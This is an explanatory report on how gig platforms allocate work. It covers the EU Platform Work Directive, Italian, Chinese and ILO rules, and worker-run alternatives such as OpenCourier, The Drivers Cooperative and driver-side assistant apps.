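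The Garante also ordered Foodinho to comply with an Italian statute that forbids platforms from excluding riders or reducing their opportunities to work because they turned down jobs. Foodinho had said that refusals affected neither riders' scores nor the orders they were offered. The statute goes further than a duty to explain or review, because it prohibits one cause of unequal work. In Zhao and Li's Hong Kong simulation, the software gave choosy couriers less work because it predicted they would refuse. A real platform that did this in Italy would probably break the law.

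### What platforms must disclose in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), or the Platform Work Directive, extends many of these duties to the whole EU. It covers automated systems that take or support decisions with a significant effect on workers, including who gets which jobs and what each job pays. Its rules on algorithms apply to self-employed workers as well as employees, with one exception described below. Platforms must tell workers in writing:

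- what kinds of decisions the systems take or support
- which categories of data and which main parameters they use, and how much each parameter counts
- how a worker's personal data or behaviour influences the decisions
- on what grounds the platform may suspend an account or refuse to pay for work.

Workers get a short version by their first working day, before any change that affects their working conditions, and whenever they ask. They can also request a detailed version.

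Under the third item, a platform that offers a courier less because that courier used to accept low pay has to disclose that past acceptances affect its offers. These disclosures could settle whether platforms do this, which researchers in the United States have struggled to determine.

The second item will be harder to apply to systems that learn. DiDi's system, for example, gave the fare much less weight late in the day than in the morning, so a single list of weights would have misled drivers for most of the day. A platform could also disclose its parameters accurately and still give G half as many orders as H.

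### Data that platforms may not use

Platforms may not use automated systems to process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or to collect any data while the worker is neither working nor offering to work. They may not try to predict whether someone will join a union or go on strike. They may not infer characteristics such as ethnic origin, migration status, health, religion or sexual orientation, or identify workers by comparing their biometric data with a database.

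These bans rule out some grounds for treating workers differently, but not the ones that matter most for dispatch. A platform can still use a courier's location during a shift, speed, ratings and record of accepted and refused jobs. From these, it could learn that courier E accepts 6 for a delivery while F wants 10, and pay E less, unless another law prevents it.

A dispatch rule can also disadvantage an ethnic group even if it uses no data on ethnicity, for instance if most of the group's members live in a zone with few restaurants. The ban on inferring ethnic origin makes it harder for a platform to detect this from its own records, so the platform might have to run a voluntary survey instead.

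### Human oversight and review

At least every two years, platforms must evaluate, with the involvement of workers' representatives, how automated decisions affect workers, including their equal treatment. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent them, which may mean changing the system or switching it off.

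A human must decide whether to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, and must make any other equally harmful decision. Losing one order to another worker is less harmful than losing an account, so software can keep assigning orders every few seconds without human approval.

Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and discuss it with a contact person who has the authority and training to deal with it. They can then request a review, and the platform must reply in writing, with reasons, within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. The rights to explanation and review don't cover "business users", a category from another EU law for people who sell goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary. This could exclude some self-employed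 workers.

Representatives and public authorities can ask for average weekly hours and average income, but averages would hide the gap between G and H. Representatives can also ask for further details about the figures. They could use that right to request the spread of incomes, though the directive doesn't list the spread among the data platforms must supply.

The part of the directive most likely to raise the lowest incomes is the presumption of employment, not the rules on algorithms. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Employees can claim the minimum wage where there is one, which limits how little G can earn but doesn't limit how much more H gets.

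### Four countries by the deadline

EU countries had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, according to a count by the news site EUobserver, reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). A day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) listed only Estonia, Italy and Slovakia.

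Some other countries have partly implemented the EU Platform Work Directive. Haász reports that Malta and Cyprus already have laws giving platform workers employment status, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic have met parts of the directive. Szabová (2026) explained in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* that the main provisions of a Czech draft law should take effect on 1 January 2027. Germany had published no draft by late September, when its upper house asked the government for one, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). France's labour minister had said in advance that the country would be late in implementing the directive.

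The delay matters because workers generally can't enforce an EU directive against a private company until their country passes a law implementing it. Until then, a courier in Berlin or Paris depends on national law and the GDPR, which applies directly. Platforms can still face large fines under existing law. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Countries that remain late in implementing a directive also risk fines. Germany had to pay €34 million over a directive on whistle-blowers.

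Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that unions fear some governments will weaken existing labour laws when they implement the directive. Governments can't use the directive as grounds for reducing the protection platform workers already have.

### The ILO convention and China's rules

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted its first convention on platform work in 2026. Simet and Bacciarelli urge governments to ratify it. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and ILO conventions normally take effect a year after the second ratification, so couriers can't yet use this one to challenge a platform's dispatch software.

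China regulates the content of delivery algorithms more directly. Since March 2022, its rules on algorithmic recommendation services have required platforms that schedule work to protect workers' pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that govern order allocation, pay, working time, rewards and penalties. Under guidance that seven national bodies issued in July 2021, food delivery platforms should base performance targets on moderate values for factors such as the number of orders, rather than on the "strictest algorithm", and should relax delivery times. They should also make sure that couriers who work normally earn at least the local minimum wage.

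Under the same guidance, a courier who has delivered for more than four hours without a break should get a fatigue warning and no new orders for 20 minutes, to prevent accidents and exhaustion. Other couriers can take the orders that come in during these breaks, but the breaks make up only about 8% of a long shift. A platform could follow all of this guidance and still send most of the good orders to the same people.

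### A courier with half the orders

Suppose G and H are couriers in Italy, where couriers now have rights under the directive as well as under older Italian law. G, who doesn't count as a business user, wants to know why H delivered 100 orders while G delivered 50 in the same hours.

G can start by asking for the detailed description of the dispatch system, which may reveal factors a courier can change. Foodinho told the Garante that it considered the rider's vehicle, phone charge and cash on hand when assigning orders. A courier who learns this can deposit the cash and bring a spare battery.

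G can also obtain a copy of their own work data, including ratings. H's data belong to H, but the two can compare records if H agrees, much as British Uber drivers pooled theirs. The platform must give couriers a private way to contact one another, which would help G find more colleagues willing to share their records. The records may not show why the software assigned a particular order to H instead of G, so G would also need an explanation from the platform.

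What G can demand next depends on the reason.

| Why G gets fewer orders | What G could demand |
|---|---|
| H waits closer to busy restaurants | An explanation, but no change |
| H rides a scooter and can take longer trips | An explanation, but no change |
| The software marked G down for sick days or a strike | A correction or compensation |
| The software sends G less work after refusals | A correction, under the Italian statute |
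| Customers give G low ratings out of prejudice | Measures against discriminatory feedback, and a correction if G can show that it cost them work |

The last three reasons may be difficult to prove. If G goes to court, the judge can order the platform to hand over relevant evidence, even if it is confidential. The platform also must not punish G for complaining.

If the reason is one of the first two, G has no right to an equal share (75 orders) or to any other number. A union could still negotiate a guaranteed number. The directive requires governments to encourage collective bargaining, including on algorithmic management, and allows them to pass laws more favourable to workers. When a platform plans a major change to its dispatch system, workers' representatives can bring in an expert to examine it, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable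 costs. The representatives could ask the expert to calculate the cost of limiting the gap between G and H, and then bargain over that limit.

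## Dispatch designed or run by workers

Before workers can bargain over how a platform divides its orders, they have to agree on the division they want. Researchers have asked drivers and couriers what division they want, and some drivers have founded their own platforms, where they can vote on the rules.

### What drivers want from dispatch

Li, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *A Bottom-Up End-User Intelligent Assistant Approach to Empower Gig Workers*, interviewed six ride-hailing drivers and held two brainstorming sessions with organisers from Chicago Rideshare Advocates. One driver cared for someone at home and wanted to stay near enough to return quickly. Hybrid cars use less fuel on local streets than on motorways, so a trip that suits their drivers may not suit others. The researchers expect that most drivers want the highest pay after costs, but that some would give up money to cut emissions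 or avoid traffic jams.

A dispatch system could grant many of these wishes without making other drivers worse off, because a trip that one driver avoids may suit another. The wishes conflict when drivers want the same trips. In *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of gig work in India, an interviewee reports that workers often complain about newcomers getting more orders and better pay than experienced workers. These workers may want the platform to treat everyone alike, or they may want it to reward experience, in which case equal treatment would annoy them.

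Other projects involve people besides the workers. *Navigating Multi-Stakeholder Incentives and Preferences* (2023) collected the preferences of three stakeholder groups, and Binns and colleagues mention research that explored interactive charts of workers' data as a way to train policymakers. Both deal with well-being in general, so a designer can get a list of needs from them but not a formula for dividing orders.

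### A vote without a winner

Voting doesn't always produce such a formula either. A cooperative might have three equally large groups of members who must choose between three dispatch rules: equal income per active hour, priority for experienced drivers, and an open list from which anyone can pick trips.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans | Experience | Open list | Equal income |
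| New full-timers | Equal income | Experience | Open list |
| Part-timers | Open list | Equal income | Experience |

Two of the three groups prefer experience to the open list, two prefer the open list to equal income, and two prefer equal income to experience, so every rule loses to one of the others. If the members vote on two rules first and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the rule.

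New York's taxi drivers have had a conflict of this kind. In *Top Dead Center*, Forman recalls that their union grew to over 30,000 members by the late 1960s and won a pension fund and higher fares. But its part-time members paid into benefit funds they would never be able to use.

### OpenCourier and the choice between hubs

Workers who can't agree on one rule could split up and use several. Liu, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Envisioning Alternative Futures for Delivery Work*, propose OpenCourier, an open protocol for delivery. A protocol is a common format that lets separate programs exchange data, as email does for different mail providers. The proposed network has four main parts:

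- Courier instances are independent hubs that receive orders and assign them. An instance can be a cooperative, a local company or a single courier.
- Registries are searchable directories of instances, which a union or a local government could run.
- Couriers use any compatible app to accept or refuse orders, name the areas they prefer, set weight limits and leave notes for colleagues, for instance about parking.
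- Requesters are the restaurants, shops and customers who send orders, and also researchers or authorities who ask for data.

The protocol leaves the assignment rule to each instance. Couriers can join several instances and take their delivery history and reputation with them. One of the paper's invented characters, a courier with a bad shoulder, joins a cooperative that spares him heavy work. He also joins a second instance, which has no record of his bad shoulder, to earn more on good days.

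The protocol can impose some duties on every instance. For example, an operator who closes a courier's account has to enter a reason because the software won't accept an empty field. But it would accept a false or meaningless reason, so couriers would still need someone to appeal to.

Couriers' freedom to leave also limits how far an instance can equalise incomes. Suppose five couriers each bring in 24 an hour, five others each bring in 16, and their instance pays all ten 20. If a neighbouring instance lets couriers keep what they bring in, the first five can move there and earn 24, leaving the others with 16. Equal pay then lasts only as long as the high earners stay for other reasons, such as their colleagues or steadier pay. Liu and colleagues recognise that instances with different pay policies could end up in unhealthy competition, but leave the network's governance to future work.

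The paper proposes a design and illustrates it with hypothetical scenarios, but doesn't test it in a trial. Small local delivery platforms already exist across the United States, which suggests some demand. They mostly rent their software from two suppliers, and it can be expensive and hard to adapt. But each platform also has to persuade customers to install another app, and a shared protocol for couriers doesn't solve that problem.

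### A driver-owned platform in New York

The Drivers Cooperative in New York City, which launched publicly in May 2021, has tried to compete directly with Uber and Lyft. Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021) reports that every driver who signed up could have one share and one vote, that the cooperative took 15% of each fare, and that drivers would divide any surplus at the end of the year.

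The cooperative set pay per mile and per minute about 10% above the city's minimum for Uber and Lyft, and fares about 5% below those companies' fares, according to *Innovator Update*, a page by The Workers Lab, one of the cooperative's funders. This leaves little money for other costs. For example, if a rival charges $40 for a ride and pays the driver the minimum of $30, the cooperative charges $38 and pays $33, which leaves it $5 for software and staff, compared with $10 for the rival.

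The figures below come from The Drivers Cooperative's *Audited Financial Statements*.

| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Income from rides | $535,318 | $6,109,126 |
| Paid to drivers | $450,582 | $5,245,966 |
| Other direct costs | $25,229 | $306,556 |
| Staff and other overheads | $377,923 | $1,208,834 |
| Loss before grants | $318,416 | $652,230 |
| Grants | $135,706 | $778,142 |
| Result | −$182,710 | +$125,912 |

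Drivers got 86% of the income from rides in 2022, and the cooperative would have made a loss without grants. To cover the same overheads without them, it would have needed more than twice as many rides. The loss before grants leaves out most of the cost of building an app, because the accounts record the $586,790 spent on it by the end of 2022 as an asset still under construction.

### Thirty dollars an hour

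By then, the cooperative mainly provided paratransit, or rides for people with disabilities, under public contracts. To attract drivers to this work, it guaranteed them $30 an hour before vehicle expenses and made up the difference if their trips paid less. Drivers could sign up for a shift as short as four hours, but to get the guarantee they had to attempt every trip and arrive on time for the first pickup (Khafagy, 2024, *The Rise and Fall of NYC's Driver-Owned Ride-Share*).

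On a four-hour shift, a driver whose trips pay $90 would get another $30, and one whose trips pay $160 would keep the $160. The guarantee narrows the gap from $70 to $40, but someone still has to decide who gets the better trips. Drivers who want the guarantee also have to give up the freedom to refuse trips, which drivers dislike losing on commercial platforms.

The cooperative said it paid about $225,000 in top-ups between February 2022 and November 2023, adding 2.5% to drivers' trip earnings. Accounts differ on whether every driver got the full amount. The dispatch software it used at first recorded trips but not working time, so drivers had to phone in their hours. Three drivers told Khafagy they had earned less than $30 an hour. Another put earnings at $15–16 an hour after expenses, but had no pay stubs to show. That figure could be right even if the cooperative kept its promise, because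 the guarantee applied before expenses. Erik Forman, the cooperative's co-founder and first president, said fewer than 1% of trips had payment problems.

### Drivers, engineers and the board

Drivers also disagreed with the people who ran the cooperative. Their elected Driver Board could certify new members and discipline drivers, but could only advise on money. In May 2023, 16 of its members called for Forman to resign and claimed that the cooperative was losing $50,000 a month. The main board called the claim "completely false". The audited accounts for the previous year showed an average loss of about $54,000 a month before grants and a small surplus after them, which is consistent with both positions. Forman stepped down that October.

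In *The Blown Head Gasket Effect*, a case study based on 16 interviews and months of observation, Tortorici (2026) traces much of the conflict to the app. In New York, a reasonably priced engineer costs $150–200 an hour, while drivers earn roughly $20–40. Engineers wanted market pay, but drivers didn't want their money spent on faulty software that lost them trips. Most interviewees saw the development of the app as the turning point.

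By December 2023, engineering and maintenance cost nearly $50,000 a month, according to a driver's message in an internal chat. That was about as much as the cooperative had left after paying drivers. The cooperative stopped paying for Google services that the app needed, and the app stopped working. The engineers and Forman kept improving the software and offered it to driver groups in other cities. According to Tortorici, the cooperative had no app for some months, and no cooperative was using the software.

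In the summer of 2024, fewer than 50 drivers worked for the cooperative full time and about 50 part time, out of 12,000 it had recruited. They drove paratransit trips as subcontractors, using another company's dispatch software. If every recruit had a vote, people who no longer drove could have outvoted those who did by more than 100 to 1, but it isn't clear how many recruits had one. Hundreds of drivers received ownership certificates at the launch, but the audited accounts list only 50 shares issued in 2021 and 4 in 2022.

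The cooperative also had trouble raising new money. A crowdfunding campaign that ended in April 2024 raised $52,172 of its $2.6 million goal, according to P2PMarketData's *The Drivers Cooperative on Wefunder 2023*. But the cooperative survived, and its members elected a new board in September 2024. A year later it was using its own app again.

### Rented software in Colorado

A sister cooperative in Colorado chose a cheaper option after its first app had trouble with maps, notifications and airport trips. It now uses software from TADA, a ride-hailing company based in Singapore. Westword's *Driver-Owned Ridershare App Relaunches With Improved Service, Same Benefits for Drivers* reports that drivers keep 80% of the fare and that riders pay 60 cents a trip towards TADA's technology. Drivers own the cooperative and vote on its decisions, but because TADA owns the app, they would probably need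 TADA to build any new assignment rule they voted for.

Sharing software makes sense for a small platform because it has fewer trips over which to spread the cost. An app that costs $50,000 a month would have added $3.64 to the cost of each of the New York cooperative's trips in 2022. It would add $25 per trip for a platform with 2,000 trips a month.

The Colorado cooperative handles about 2,000 trips a month, according to GEO's *Drivers Cooperative wants to treat drivers better, but faces one big challenge*. Around 90 to 100 of its 1,200 drivers are logged on at any given time. That works out to about 67 trips a day, or less than one for each driver logged on. Many of these drivers presumably take trips through other apps while they wait. No assignment rule could give them all a living from so few trips, and a fair rule would mostly spread the waiting time evenly among them.

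More drivers would shorten passengers' waits and might bring in more customers, but until demand grew, each driver would get fewer trips. A commercial platform can get through this period with investors' money, while a cooperative has to find grants or ask its members to put up with low earnings.

Owning the platform doesn't give drivers the protections of employment. Under Drivers Cooperative-Colorado's *Membership Agreement Form*, driver-owners sign as independent contractors and have no right to workers' compensation if they are injured. Many drivers also don't own the platform yet. Shareable's *Driving change* reports over 620 members and another 3,000 drivers on their way to membership.

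### How many worker-owned platforms last

Tortorici (2025), in *Mapping Platform Cooperatives*, tried to count platform cooperatives worldwide. About 245 organisations received the survey and 86 replied, of which 27 were active cooperatives doing business mainly through an online platform. These 27 cover many kinds of work besides rides and deliveries. Tortorici also identified more than 60 organisations that had failed or become inactive. Among the organisations that replied, registrations peaked at ten in 2021, then fell to six in 2022 and four in 2023.

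The survey shows that active platform cooperatives are rare after a decade of enthusiasm for the idea. Its numbers don't give a survival rate, because nobody knows how many of the organisations that didn't reply are still running. Many ordinary start-ups fail too, and without a comparison group the survey can't show whether platform cooperatives fail more often.

A feasibility analysis listed by SCOOP, a Dutch research programme on cooperation, counts taxi rides among the fields where platform cooperatives are most likely to overcome their difficulties. The New York case is evidence against this, but it is weak evidence because it covers only one cooperative in a very expensive city. Cooperatives may be more likely to succeed if they share the cost of software. CoopCycle, for example, is a federation of around 40 delivery riders' cooperatives that owns and governs one platform, which its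 members adapt to their own needs.

### Assistants that judge offers

A driver can also get help without leaving Uber or Lyft. Li and colleagues propose an assistant that runs on the driver's phone next to the platform's app and doesn't need the platform's cooperation. It would read each offer from the screen, combine it with data that other drivers share, and advise the driver according to goals the driver has set.

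An offer that pays $15, takes 40 minutes including the pickup, and uses $3 of fuel comes to $18 an hour after fuel. If drivers nearby have lately been making $22 after fuel, the assistant would suggest waiting for a better offer. It might recommend the same offer to a driver who has to be home soon, because the trip ends two streets from home. Drivers would state such preferences themselves, so the assistant wouldn't need to infer them from past trips, which is how HCRide gets them.

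Drivers could also use shared records to test their suspicions. Some told Li and colleagues that the platform stops sending them trips when they are close to earning a bonus. A few hundred drivers could check this by comparing the offers they got just before a bonus with those that other drivers got in the same area at the same time.

Li and colleagues' assistant is a proposal, so there are no results on whether it raises earnings. Simpler tools already exist. *Gig2Gether* (2025) presents one that lets gig workers share data with each other. Driver's Seat, a cooperative, has piloted an app that helps drivers work out which hours and platforms pay best. According to the DRK Foundation, the cooperative sells analyses of drivers' data to city planners and plans to pay its driver-owners dividends if it makes a profit.

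The benefit of such advice depends on how many drivers follow it. If a few refuse the worst offers, those offers go to drivers without an assistant, much as careful drivers gained at others' expense in the Delft simulation. If most drivers refuse them, the platform has to pay more or leave customers waiting, and the assistant starts to work like a union. Advice on where to wait, by contrast, becomes less useful as more drivers follow it. The first ten drivers who learn that the airport is busy may all get good trips, but the next two hundred would mostly find a queue.
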